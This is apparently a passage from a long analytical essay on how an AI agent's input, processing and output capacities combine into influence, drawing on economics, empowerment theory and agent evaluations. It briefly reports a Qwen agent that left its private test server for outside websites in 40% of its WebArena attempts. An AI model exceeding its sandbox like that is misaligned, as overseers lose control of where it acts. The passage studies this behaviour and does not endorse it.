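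Regularity also makes scientific knowledge powerful. Somebody who knows which catalyst to use in the Haber process, which makes ammonia from nitrogen and hydrogen, can produce fertiliser or explosives in huge quantities, provided they also have a factory and raw materials and know what is in the tanks. Knowledge of the catalyst stays useful from one factory to the next, whereas a password is a fact about one particular lock. So a little information about the natural world can sometimes give someone a great deal of influence, even where nobody has built a lock.

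Gaps in this kind of knowledge add up. If the agent in the tape model doesn't know a tenth of the operations, each unknown one may scramble a bit the agent relies on. The number of bits it can still rely on falls exponentially, halving after about seven times as many operations as the tape has positions. An agent that acts through a long chain of processes it only partly understands will gradually lose control of the result, even if it begins with the right key.

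People deliberately build many locks into their institutions, gathering a large means of action in one place and making it easy to use for whoever has a small piece of information. A bank lets a customer move a fortune with a short code, a safe opens for anyone who has the combination, and governments protect nuclear weapons with launch codes. An agent that works among such institutions can therefore gain far more from a few well-chosen facts than one that can act only on the natural world.

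The people who build locks also try to prevent this. An agent that could try a million passwords a second would need about 18 years, on average, to find a 50-bit one, and most systems block a user after a few wrong attempts. The owner can also change the password, which reduces the influence of an agent that knew the old one to a billionth of a bit again. A password is only as useful as what it unlocks, so the password to an empty account is worthless. A thief who steals the login of the richest player in an online game gets all that player's resources, but has to understand the game to do much with them. The information multiplies output capacity that somebody else has built up, and the agent needs processing capacity to use that output capacity.

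### When sensing and acting compete

In all these examples, an extra observation either increases the agent's influence or leaves it unchanged. But sensing and acting can interfere with each other. In *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025) measure the information that flows in each direction between an agent and its environment, and prove that the two flows share a limit.

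*Plasticity* is the flow of information from an agent's observations into its actions. It is the sum, over all steps, of how much the observations so far reveal about the next action beyond what the earlier actions already reveal. A warehouse program that runs through a fixed sequence has zero plasticity, however good its cameras are. An agent that watches flips of a fair coin and copies each result has 1 bit of plasticity per step.

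Empowerment measures how much information flows from an agent's actions to its later observations. Abel and colleagues use a version in which the agent can react to what it observes along the way instead of fixing its actions in advance. The agent's maximum empowerment then also depends on its memory and compute, because limits on either rule out some strategies it could otherwise follow.

An agent turns observations into actions, and an environment turns actions into observations. Swapping the words "action" and "observation" turns each definition into the other, so the agent's plasticity is the environment's empowerment, and the agent's empowerment is the environment's plasticity. In a game of poker, for example, Alice is part of Bob's environment. With more chips, she can choose from more bets, which increases both her empowerment and how much her play can affect Bob's. The symmetry also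 means that an agent has no empowerment, whatever its abilities, if its environment doesn't respond to its actions.

The limit comes from a conservation law. Over any period, the mutual information between the agent's actions and its observations splits exactly into the two flows. That total can't exceed the amount of information that either the actions or the observations can hold. For a period of *n* steps, with logarithms to base 2, this gives

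empowerment + plasticity ≤ *n* × the smaller of log(number of possible actions) and log(number of possible observations)

Abel and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a light and a lever. The mouse can see only the light in its own room, and it can pull the lever or move to a neighbouring room. In the leftmost room, the lever does nothing and a coin toss determines whether the light is on. The lever works more often in each room further right, until in the rightmost room the mouse has full control of the light. The light has only two states, so the two flows together can't exceed 1 bit per step.

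A simplified version of the middle room shows how they share that bit. Suppose the mouse chooses "on" or "off", the lever obeys half the time, and a coin flip sets the light the rest of the time. The light then matches the mouse's choice three times out of four. This gives the mouse 0.19 bits of influence per step, and the remaining 0.81 bits are information from the environment, to which the mouse could respond. On the far left, the whole bit is information from the environment, while on the far right the mouse controls all of it.

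This can matter if the world changes. If the coin slowly becomes biased, a mouse that stays on the far right will never find out, because the light there shows only what the mouse has done. Pacelli and Theodorou's work on sensors relies on a similar effect, in which a good controller leaves less variation for its sensor to measure.

The theorem covers only the information that actually flows between one particular agent and one particular environment, so it is narrower than the example suggests. By this measure, an agent that follows a fixed rule without randomness has no empowerment. Anyone who knew the rule and the past observations could predict its next action, so the action adds no new information. A planner that sees the angle of every parcel and always turns the label towards the scanner would score zero, although it decides how every parcel arrives. The agent that reaches the maximum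 acts at random in an environment that copies it. We can therefore infer little from the trade-off about how well an agent can steer towards a goal. The trade-off also does not limit what the agent could do if it chose differently, which is what empowerment usually measures.

Plasticity has a similar gap. In a completely predictable environment, every agent has zero plasticity because its observations could not have been different. Even an agent that changes its behaviour because of what it reads in a fixed manual scores zero. Abel and colleagues suggest that measuring the effect on the agent's memory or beliefs, instead of its actions, would avoid this problem.

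The limit also does little to constrain agents that learn first and act later, because it applies only when both flows cover the same period. The mouse can spend ten steps on the far left watching the coin, walk to the far right, and spend ten steps controlling the light. Each flow can then reach its maximum in its own period.

The password example shows how little action such an agent may have to give up in order to sense. Suppose it can receive and send 1,000 bits a second. Reading the 50-bit password takes a twentieth of a second, and sending the million-bit message takes almost 17 minutes. The agent spends very little of its time sensing, but without that the rest of its time would be nearly worthless. The competition between sensing and acting becomes serious if the world changes as fast as the agent can act. If the owner replaces the password every tenth of a second, the agent has to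 read and re-enter 500 bits of password each second, which leaves at most 500 for its message. If the owner replaces it every twentieth of a second, keeping up leaves nothing for the message.

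## Products, minimums and averages as models of total influence

The password example does not follow *W* = *I* × *P* × *O*, and neither do the warehouse arms that keep moving boxes with every camera off. Economists have long compared other ways to combine factors, to understand how labour and machines together determine an economy's output. Four of their formulas are useful here, and in each one the weights *a*, *b* and *c* add up to 1.

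- **Weighted product** (Cobb-Douglas): *W* = *I*^*a* × *P*^*b* × *O*^*c*. A 1% increase in processing capacity raises influence by about *b*%, however much or little there is of the other two.
- **Minimum** (Leontief): *W* = min(*I*, *P*, *O*). No amount of one factor makes up for a shortage of another.
- **Average**: *W* = *aI* + *bP* + *cO*. One factor can replace another at a fixed rate, without limit.
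- **Constant elasticity of substitution** (CES): *W* = (*aI*^*ρ* + *bP*^*ρ* + *cO*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*). The number *ρ* sets how well the factors replace each other.

The **elasticity of substitution**, *σ* = 1/(1 − *ρ*), expresses the same thing as *ρ* on a more convenient scale. Suppose a system has four times as much processing capacity as output capacity, and the weights are equal. If it loses a little output capacity, it needs 4^(1/*σ*) times that amount in extra processing capacity to keep its influence unchanged. That is twice the loss if *σ* is 2, four times if *σ* is 1, and 16 times if *σ* is 0.5.

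The other three formulas are special cases of CES, which becomes the average when *σ* is infinite, the weighted product when *σ* approaches 1, and the minimum when *σ* approaches zero. Economists call factors substitutes if *σ* is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

### A thousandfold increase in processing

Suppose all three capacities start at 1 and all the weights are one third, so that every formula gives an influence of 1. Processing capacity then rises to 1,000 while the others stay the same. The last column shows the influence if output capacity also falls to zero.

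| Formula | Influence with *P* = 1,000 | Influence with *P* = 1,000 and *O* = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain product | 1,000 | 0 |
| Weighted product | 10 | 0 |
| Average | 334 | 333.7 |
| Minimum | 1 | 0 |
| CES, *σ* = 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| CES, *σ* = 2 | 126 | 118 |

The plain product gives a much larger result than the weighted product because it also scales differently. Doubling all three capacities multiplies the plain product by eight but only doubles the result of every other formula.

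With *σ* = 0.5, the CES formula simplifies to 3/(1/*I* + 1/*P* + 1/*O*). Raising *P* to 1,000 while *I* and *O* stay at 1 gives 3/2.001, or about 1.5. Unlimited processing would only remove the 0.001 from the denominator, so the ceiling is 1.5. Every elasticity below 1 implies a ceiling, but it can be too high to matter much. At 0.9 the ceiling is 38, and a thousandfold increase in processing raises total influence only to 5.9.

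If the elasticity *σ* is 1 or less, influence is zero whenever any factor is zero. If *σ* is above 1, a system with zero output can still have positive influence, which makes no sense because it cannot affect anything. A system with zero input can have influence, since the blind arms still move boxes. A single elasticity therefore can't make output essential and input replaceable at the same time. One solution is to combine input and processing first, using an elasticity above 1, and then combine the result with output using an elasticity of 1 or less.

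### How the arrangement of the work decides the formula

Suppose the warehouse's cameras, planner and arm each need 20 seconds per box. If the system finishes one box before it starts the next, each box takes 60 seconds. A planner a thousand times as fast cuts this to 40.02 seconds, so the system moves 1.5 times as many boxes. The CES formula with an elasticity of 0.5 describes this case, and any other in which the times of successive stages add up. But the stages could overlap, with the cameras filming the third box while the planner works on the second and the arm moves the first. The slowest stage then determines the rate, as in the minimum model, and a faster planner doesn't increase the number of boxes moved.

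*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example from AI training. Suppose training a model requires two processes, and the total compute is the sum of what each uses. If AI systems help to improve only one process, further improvements to it soon have little effect on the total. For instance, if each process uses half the compute, reducing one's use by a factor of a thousand only almost halves the total.

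Capacities add when each can do the job alone. If the company opens a second automated warehouse, its total capacity is the sum of what the two warehouses can move.

Multiplication is right when every step must succeed and the chances of success are independent. If the cameras identify a box correctly 90% of the time, the planner picks the right bay 50% of the time and the arm delivers the box safely 80% of the time, 36% of boxes arrive safely in the right bay. Because no chance can exceed 100%, improving the planner alone could at most double this result, to 72%.

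Some product formulas are true by definition. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) calculates total AI labour as compute multiplied by computational efficiency, where efficiency means labour per unit of compute. The result measures the amount of labour but not what that labour achieves.

The order of the steps can also matter, and no formula with three numbers includes it. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) builds on the economist Michael Kremer's O-ring theory, in which one faulty component can ruin a whole product, and adds the time taken by every hand-over between a person and an AI system. Suppose a job has three steps that each take a person ten minutes and an AI system almost no time, and each hand-over takes five minutes. If a person does the first and last steps, automating the middle one saves nothing, because the two hand-overs use up the ten minutes saved. If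 the AI system already does one of those steps, automating the middle one cuts the job from 25 minutes to 15. If it already does both, automating the middle one cuts the job from 20 minutes to almost none.

### Logarithms and the choice of units

Taking logarithms turns the weighted product into a sum:

log *W* = *a* log *I* + *b* log *P* + *c* log *O*

Whether two choices multiply or add depends only on whether one counts options or bits, because bits are logarithms. If a planner can send a box to any of eight bays and set it down in any of four orientations, it has 8 × 4 = 32 options, or 3 + 2 = 5 bits.

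The scale used to measure influence can create or hide a multiplicative pattern in the same way. Suppose a warehouse sorts 100 boxes an hour, and either a better planner or extra arms alone would raise this to 200. If both together give 400, the effects multiply in boxes per hour but add on a logarithmic scale. If both together give 300, the effects add in boxes per hour. But they multiply on a score that starts at 2 and doubles with every further 100 boxes, because the four results become 2, 4, 4 and 8.

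However, some patterns remain after any change of scale. If extra arms add nothing with the old planner but help with the new one, the benefit of each improvement depends on the other, whatever scale is used, as long as it ranks the results in the same order.

The factors also need units, and intelligence has no natural one. Cunningham and colleagues define capability as the exponential of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many tests. On this definition, a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency raises capability by about 6.5%. If they had used the square of this measure, the figure would be about 13%. But a 1% gain in capability would then add only half as much to research, so the effect of efficiency on research would be the same. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, faces the same problem with the level of technology and likewise uses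 only ratios that do not depend on its units. The claim that doubling intelligence doubles influence therefore has a definite meaning only if the scale for measuring intelligence is specified.

### Can abundant AI labour replace compute in AI research?

The best-studied real case is AI research. Companies find better algorithms by combining the work of researchers with compute for experiments. As AI systems take over more of the research, a company could multiply its labour much faster than it can buy chips. Whether progress would speed up as much depends on how easily labour can substitute for compute, which economists call the elasticity of substitution.

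The research organisation Epoch AI has argued that compute would soon become a bottleneck. It knew of no good estimate of the elasticity of substitution for AI research, so it used the 0.7 that Oberfield and Raval had found in 2014 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. With that figure, Epoch argued, an acceleration driven by software alone would end before efficiency had improved tenfold.

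Tom Davidson replies in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He first reconstructs the objection with a CES formula that gives labour and compute equal weights. If compute stays at today's level while labour grows without limit, the formula gives the maximum speed of progress relative to today's.

| Elasticity of substitution | Highest possible speed-up |
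|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.67 | 4 |
| 0.71 | 6 |
| 0.83 | 32 |
| 0.87 | 102 |
| 0.91 | 1,024 |
| 1 | no limit |

According to Davidson, economists' estimates of the elasticity of substitution in other industries run from about 0.45 to 0.87. If AI research is similar, even an unlimited number of brilliant AI researchers could make it at most about a hundred times as fast, and perhaps only twice as fast.

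These ceilings depend on the equal weights as much as on the elasticity. Critics of the calculation imagine a company with today's researchers but only an abacus for compute. If the company assumed equal weights and an elasticity of 0.67, it would conclude that no computer could make its research more than four times as fast. The equal weights would be the mistake, because compute would be so scarce that nearly all the weight should go to it.

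Today's weights can be estimated from spending. If a company divides its money sensibly, a factor's share of the budget is roughly the percentage by which 1% more of that factor raises research output. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, put compute's share at about two thirds. With that weight, the ceiling falls from 32 to about 8 at an elasticity of 0.83, and from 6 to about 3 at 0.71. These lower ceilings make the objection much stronger than in Davidson's version.

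Ho and Whitfill also show that compute can slow research without setting an upper limit on it. If research effort is a weighted product of labour and compute, with two thirds of the weight on compute, doubling labour alone raises effort by only 26%. This weighting reduces their estimates of how much progress extra AI labour brings to a third of what they would otherwise be, which is too little for progress to keep accelerating by itself.

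### Davidson's case against the bottleneck

Davidson thinks the elasticity in AI research is probably between 0.83 and 1, higher than in manufacturing. Part of the argument is that economists estimate elasticity from data that usually cover changes of about a factor of two in the ratio of labour to capital, while AI could increase research labour by many factors of ten. The CES formula is a convenient curve that nobody has tested over such a range.

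With equal weights, doubling labour raises output by 33% if the elasticity is 0.5 and by 41% if it is 1, a difference that noisy data could easily hide. But if labour grows a thousandfold, output grows to about 2 times its original level in the first case and 32 times in the second.

Estimates over longer periods also tend to be higher, because firms reorganise production around whichever factor has become plentiful. This takes years or decades in most industries, but Davidson suggests that fast AI researchers could do it in days or weeks. However, reorganising research might itself require experiments.

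The manufacturing estimates also describe the effect of adding workers, rather than making them smarter or faster. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. This suggests that quality matters a great deal, though the eight were guessing about a situation none of them has seen.

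Another argument is that research needs experiments, and compute is only a means of running them. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* also predicts that such gains will progressively speed up experiments and training runs. A sceptic can answer that only experiments near the size of the largest models matter, and that better algorithms don't increase their number because companies use the savings to train larger models. Davidson replies that over the past ten years the largest training runs grew faster than the supply of chips, so the world could run fewer of these experiments, yet algorithmic progress did not slow.

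That reply is the best evidence on Davidson's side, but researchers kept up the pace partly because they always had larger models to try ideas on. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Gundlach and colleagues showing that algorithmic progress has so far mostly benefited large training runs. Researchers with a fixed stock of chips might not find such improvements.

Davidson also finds the low ceilings implausible in themselves. Unlimited researchers could design better experiments, stop failing ones early, extrapolate from smaller models and optimise every piece of software. They could also look for routes to better AI that need few experiments, and only one of those routes would have to work. This argument against a ceiling of 2 seems right, but it is a judgement about what researchers could achieve, and a sceptic can expect less from the same methods.

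Within Davidson's preferred range of elasticities, the remaining bottleneck hardly matters at first. Tenfold labour gives a speed-up of 2.8 at an elasticity of 0.83 and 3.2 at an elasticity of 1. Davidson considers the difference small until labour has grown about 100,000-fold, but that threshold seems too high, since the formula already gives 10 and 32 at a thousandfold. Overall, Davidson estimates a 10–40% chance that software alone could multiply effective training compute (compute adjusted for the efficiency of the algorithms) by at least 100,000 within a year.

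### Why the direct estimates disagree

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimate the elasticity for AI research directly, using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how much compute per researcher the companies used as compute became cheaper relative to researchers' wages. The elasticity is 1 if a company doubles its compute per researcher when the relative price of compute halves, and higher if it more than doubles it.

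Measured this way, the elasticity is 2.58, so labour and compute replace each other easily. But companies keep training larger models, so an experiment of a given size relative to those models needs more compute each year. Whitfill and Wu therefore also measure compute by the number of experiments a company could run at the size of its largest models, and the estimate drops to −0.10. Elasticity cannot be negative in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

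Both numbers come from the same history, in which companies spent a growing share of their research money on compute. Each unit of compute was getting cheaper, so the growing share means companies were replacing other inputs with compute, which points to substitutes. But the price of a full-size experiment was rising faster than wages, because the models grew faster than chips got cheaper. If companies spent a larger share on experiments even as the price rose, they probably couldn't do without them, which points to complements.

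The data are not enough to choose between the two versions. Whitfill and Wu had only one figure for how OpenAI divided its compute, a ratio of one part research to three parts training in 2024, and they applied it to every company in every year. That makes the number of full-size experiments constant, so the data contain no example of what happens when it changes. They warn that this could make the near-zero estimate badly wrong. The ratio is also in doubt. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that OpenAI put only 10% of its 2024 research and development compute into final training runs and 90% into experiments.

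The estimate for raw compute is based on better data but is not very stable. It falls to 1.49 using only the years from 2020, and to 0.89 when compute prices are calculated differently. Whitfill and Wu call the results of all their robustness checks qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below 1 and so implies a ceiling on speed. With equal weights, that ceiling would be about 300 times today's speed.

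Work from 2026 has not settled the question. Cunningham and colleagues call Whitfill and Wu's findings inconclusive. They suggest that companies randomly vary how much labour and compute teams get and compare the teams' progress, perhaps using AI labour to save money. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more their teams would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. However, doubling labour gives nearly the same result at very different elasticities of substitution, so it would be better to ask about a hundredfold increase.

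Chan, Winter and colleagues, some of whom work at OpenAI and Anthropic, also find the evidence mixed in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026). They think limited compute would probably prevent a self-sustaining acceleration if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. It is unclear whether experiments have to grow this much. Small ones may reveal little about what works in very large models, but researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small scales and might learn to do it better.

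Tadepalli studies a related elasticity, between the tasks that make up AI research, and leaves compute for experiments out of the model. The elasticity has a central value of 0.61 and a range from 0 to 0.83. In this model, AI can improve by doing more of the tasks or by doing more work per unit of compute, and the slower improvement determines the long-run rate of progress. Both were fast enough for self-sustaining acceleration in 49% of simulations, but Tadepalli does not treat this share as a probability. Uncertainty about how quickly AI becomes more efficient accounted for 45% of the uncertainty in the result, while uncertainty about the elasticity accounted for very little. So acceleration is possible even if the elasticity between tasks is low, provided that AI takes over the remaining tasks quickly enough.

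Tadepalli took 0.61 from *GATE* (2025), Epoch's economic model of AI automation. *GATE* holds the elasticity between human and AI labour constant, though according to its documentation the real relationship is probably more complex and changes over time. The elasticity between AI labour and compute may change too. It could be high while researchers still have wasteful experiments to eliminate, then low once every remaining experiment is necessary.

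### Scientists and their untested ideas

Other sciences have a similar imbalance, with laboratory work as the limit instead of compute. AI can make hypotheses much easier to produce, but many still need an experiment, so scientists may end up with more ideas than they can test.

If a laboratory has ten ideas a month and can test eight, its backlog of untested ideas grows by two a month. If AI doubles the number of ideas and testing stays the same, the backlog grows by 12 a month. If AI also raises the number of tests from eight to 12, the backlog still grows by eight a month, even though the laboratory completes 50% more tests. A growing backlog shows that ideas are arriving faster than the laboratory can test them, but completed research may still have increased substantially.

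Extra ideas can be useful even if the number of tests is fixed, because a scientist who can run only eight tests can choose the best eight of 20 ideas. How much this helps depends on how well scientists or AI systems can recognise promising ideas before testing them. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) recommends choosing experiments by their plausibility, their cost and how much uncertainty a result would remove. If these choices are good, reasoning replaces some laboratory work.

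How much testing holds back progress also depends on the field. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) points out that proof-checking software has made validation in mathematics much easier. The same software can't check whether a drug works in patients, although AI might speed up clinical trials by finding suitable participants. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls the validation of AI-generated ideas a new bottleneck in science. That description fits laboratory biology better than mathematics, where a computer can both find a proof and check it.

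### Weak links

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, the economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026) apply the CES formula to a whole economy in which every product requires many tasks. They call the tasks "weak links" because the elasticity of substitution between them is well below 1, so the scarcest tasks limit total output. In their model, machines can fully replace people within a task, but no task can fully replace another. Total output therefore stays finite even if the output of most tasks rises to infinity.

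When a job consists of tasks done in sequence, the gains in speed from automating them arrive late. Suppose a job has ten such tasks, each taking a tenth of the time, and AI makes them instantaneous one by one. The job goes twice as fast after five tasks are automated and ten times as fast after nine, but the last task limits its speed until that is automated too.

Jones and Tonetti find something similar in American history. They estimate that if businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, but machines had kept improving at the tasks they already did, productivity growth up to 2023 would have been 87% lower. Most of the benefit came from moving more tasks from people to machines. The figures are preliminary, and they used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to work out which tasks businesses had automated and when, a step they call "heroic". They also assumed an elasticity below 1, so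 their results show what weak links would imply but don't test whether the links are weak.

Their simulations of the future depend heavily on how fast automation spreads. If AI continues the historical pattern, economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, weak links delay explosive growth but don't prevent it, and incomes in the model become infinite around 2060, once machines have taken over the last tasks.

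In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones points out that people with a desktop computer today have about 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, but they are not 100 million times as productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but somebody still has to decide which matrix to invert. Similarly, an AI system that is far better than people at only some of the steps may add much less to production than one would expect from its best abilities.

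Jones adds that weak links may speed up the risks from AI even while they slow the benefits, because a person can stop a chain of tasks by breaking only one of them. In the job with ten tasks, slowing one task a hundredfold cuts output by 91%, whereas speeding it up a hundredfold adds only 11%. Jones's example is an AI system superhuman only at software engineering, which a bad actor could use to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. The other capacities still matter, since the attacker needs access and some knowledge of the target. But a formula fitted to how much an AI system can produce could badly underestimate how much damage it can do.

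## Experiments that change one capacity at a time

Most of the evidence on how the capacities combine has come from economics. AI agents allow a more direct test, because an experimenter can take away an agent's memory, change its tools or shorten its messages without changing anything else. Researchers have recently done all three, mostly to evaluate or improve agents, but their results also bear on the formulas for influence.

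### Estimating influence from an agent's records

Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, estimate influence from records of what agents read and did. Empowerment is usually a maximum over all the ways an agent could act. They measure *effective empowerment* instead, which uses the actions the agent really chooses:

effective empowerment = *I*(*A*;*S*′|*S*), averaged over the states the agent visits

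Here *S* is the current state, *A* is the next action, and *S*′ is the state a random number of steps later, with smaller numbers more likely. The score depends on the agent's processing as well as its interface. An agent with many useful actions still scores close to zero if it gets stuck in a loop.

The estimate takes four steps:

1. Each record supplies many sets of three texts: an observation, the action that followed it and a later observation.
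2. A language model turns each text into a list of numbers, so that two differently worded descriptions of the same state get similar lists.
3. A neural network learns to pick the true later observation out of a set that also contains observations from other records. It does this once with the current observation alone and once with the action as well.
4. The average difference between the two scores estimates how much the action adds. If knowing the action doubles the probability of what later happened, it adds one bit.

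An agent that followed a fixed rule would score zero, as in Abel and colleagues' version of empowerment. Song and colleagues avoid this by giving the agents many different goals, so that the same state can lead to different actions.

They checked the method on two text games small enough for a direct calculation. In one, the agent moves around a grid with boxes in the way. The other is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves disks between three rods. The method ranked the states in nearly the same order as the direct calculation, with rank correlations between 0.80 and 0.94, where 1 means the same order. On the grid, when the wording of the descriptions varied, the new method was typically wrong by 0.05 bits, compared with 0.30 bits for a simple count of outcomes.

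Changes to processing had large effects in these games. When the researchers removed the instruction to reason before acting, effective empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits on the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi. Showing the agent its last three responses, instead of none, raised effective empowerment from about 0.3 to 0.4 bits in the Tower of Hanoi. Larger Qwen2.5 models scored higher than smaller ones, but size made no clear difference among the Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 models. Across all these changes, agents with higher effective empowerment tended to reach their goals more often or sooner.

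The researchers then made the games harder by adding boxes or disks, and compared the agents' effective empowerment with the channel capacity, which is the most any agent could achieve in the same game. The agents achieved a smaller share of this maximum in the harder games. The comparison partly separates the effects of the interface and the processing, because the rules of the game set the maximum, while an agent's share of it depends on how well the agent uses those rules.

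### Control without success

Song and colleagues also tested four models on WebArena, a set of realistic websites on a private server. Their performance score gives more credit for finishing a task in fewer steps. On three of the four sites, this score rose with effective empowerment, with rank correlations between 0.83 and 0.94. Over the whole test the correlation was only 0.39, and four models are too few to establish much.

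On the fourth site, an online shop, performance hardly varied with effective empowerment. Agents could move around the shop well enough, but tasks such as finding a product's price range also required reasoning about numbers. The researchers suggest that this reasoning limited performance, in which case more control over the pages would not have helped.

A second failure involved a Qwen model on a copy of the discussion site Reddit. In 40% of its attempts, it left the private server and went to outside websites, including the real Reddit. The wide variety of pages it reached raised its score, but it did poorly at its tasks.

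The third came from a customer-service test with three sizes of Qwen model. On airline tasks, effective empowerment rose with model size, from 0.59 to 0.71 to 0.74 bits, and so did performance. On retail tasks, empowerment fell with size. All three models failed at least 93% of these tasks, and the smaller ones invented many different invalid commands. Each command produced a different error message, so the agent's actions had a large effect on what it read next, but not a useful one. Varied mistakes can therefore raise an estimate of empowerment without giving the agent more control.

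The measure worked better at detecting access to new powers. In a modified version of the shop's administration pages, the agent first had to find a hidden username and password and log in. GPT-4o did this in 137 of 182 attempts with a memory of one step, but failed without memory. Typing valid login details scored 0.27 bits on average, and typing invalid ones scored −0.09. True mutual information cannot be negative, so the −0.09 gives an idea of the method's error. As with the password that protects a large channel, the agent's access to everything behind the login depends on remembering one step.

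### The same models with different tools

The clearest test of two factors together comes from computer maintenance. Many websites run on dozens of small programs called services, and when one fails, the symptoms spread to others. Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Tool Design for Agentic RCA*, gave agents the measurements from 375 such failures and asked which service had failed and how. They crossed four Qwen models with four sets of tools:

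- *Python only*: the agent writes its own programs to analyse the data.
- *Data access*: ready-made tools look up measurements and summarise them.
- *Analysis*: further tools detect anomalies and relationships.
- *Diagnosis*: these tools suggest a likely culprit.

In the table, the first number is the percentage of cases in which the agent found the right service. The second is the percentage in which it named the right kind of failure. Guessing among the five kinds would give 20%.

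| Model | Python only | Data access | Data access and analysis | All but Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 15 / 18 | 29 / 24 | 60 / 29 | 46 / 26 |
| Qwen3-32B | 40 / 24 | 45 / 23 | 50 / 28 | 54 / 31 |
| Qwen3-235B | 36 / 24 | 45 / 24 | 64 / 39 | 69 / 41 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 85 / 41 | 53 / 24 | 64 / 47 | 78 / 49 |

Tools and model quality substitute for each other when the task is to find the right service. Replacing Python with the data access and analysis tools raises the weakest model's result by 45 points but lowers the strongest model's by 21, because the strongest model writes better analyses than the tools provide.

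Better models and analysis tools look like complements for naming the kind of failure, meaning that each helps more when combined with the other. With data access alone, all four models do hardly better than guessing. Adding the analysis tools gains 4 points for the weakest model and 23 for the strongest. Rescaling the scores can't remove this pattern, because the four models start with almost the same score and end far apart.

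So one experiment, with the same agents and failures, supports two different formulas depending on the question. It is also confounded, because changing the tools changes both what information the model gets and how much of the processing it does itself. All the tool sets draw on the same data, but the analysis and diagnosis tools do some of the processing for the model.

More information sometimes made the strongest model worse. It found the right service in 83% of cases with the diagnosis tools alone, but in 78% when it also had the analysis tools, although the diagnosis tools still suggested the same service almost every time. The agent abandoned a correct suggestion in 9% of cases, up from 4%, often because the analysis tools had shown another anomaly. In all the simple formulas for influence, raising one factor never lowers the result, but real agents can do worse with extra input when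 they handle it badly.

Too many tools can cause a similar problem. *OSWorld-MCP* (2025) tests agents that operate a computer and can call 158 tools. On tasks where tools help, accuracy was 24.9% when a search step first selected relevant tools and 18.0% without that step. The long list of descriptions made the agents less likely to use any tool. *Lita* (2025) found that strong coding models do about as well with only a text terminal as with a fuller set of tools, and sometimes better, while weaker models need the extra tools.

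Extra noise in the input does not always affect an agent's results much. In *LEGION* (2026), agents investigate attacks on a company by searching its records. Tripling the harmless but suspicious-looking activity, or the number of recorded events per employee, did not significantly change the results. Because the agents searched for what they needed, the amount of data available to them was a poor measure of their input capacity.

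Many published comparisons are harder to interpret than these. *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (2026), a critical review, cites a well-known program for repairing software. Its developers compared it with agents that used other models and other supporting software, so any of these differences could explain a gap in scores.

### Larger budgets for each task

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, varies how many tokens a model may use on each task. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software tasks by about 25%. About 8% of AISI's own cybersecurity tasks needed more than 10 million tokens, and some needed 50 million. On a set of health questions, where a model gets little feedback on its answers, every model stopped improving within its usual budget.

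AISI also varied both the model and the token budget, testing seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on a simulated 32-step attack. With 10 million tokens, the average number of completed steps rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6. Raising the budget tenfold, to 100 million tokens, improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of a plateau. Each tenfold increase added roughly the same number of steps.

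The gain looks larger when measured by the length of task a model can complete. With a budget of 2.5 million tokens, the best current models had an 80% success rate on cybersecurity tasks of about 2 hours, and with 50 million tokens they reached the same rate on tasks of 14 hours.

AISI found that the larger budget lengthens these tasks by a larger factor for newer models than for older ones. For models released over the past year, the trend is about 60% steeper with the larger budget. On this scale, the effects of model quality and budget do more than multiply, since simple multiplication would give every model the same factor. However, newer models also did worse than their predecessors on somewhere between 10% and 30% of individual tasks.

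The result does not test *W* = *I* × *P* × *O*, however, because model quality and computation per task are both part of processing capacity. The token budget also affects input and output, since an agent with more tokens can read more files, run more commands and try again after a failure, as well as think for longer. AISI says it cannot tell exactly how much of the improvement comes from the model and how much from the software around it.

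The test itself can also hide an effect. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that a score may stop rising because the evaluation's rules prevent a model from using more computation. Tasks may instead be too easy to show a model's limits. According to AISI, models with no cap on tokens succeeded so often at its narrower tasks that it could not calculate how long a task they could handle.

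### Persuasion

Empowerment estimates leave out influence over people's beliefs, which experimenters can measure by asking people the same question before and after a conversation. Researchers have tested how this influence depends on each of the three capacities. The input is the listener's replies and personal details, the model and its training determine the processing, and the output is the system's messages.

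*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments that tested 19 models with 76,977 people in the UK. Each person rated a political statement from 0 to 100, usually talked with a model that argued for one side, and rated the statement again. The researchers varied the model, its training, its instructions and whether it had personal details about the participant.

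| Change | Extra persuasion (points) |
|---|---|
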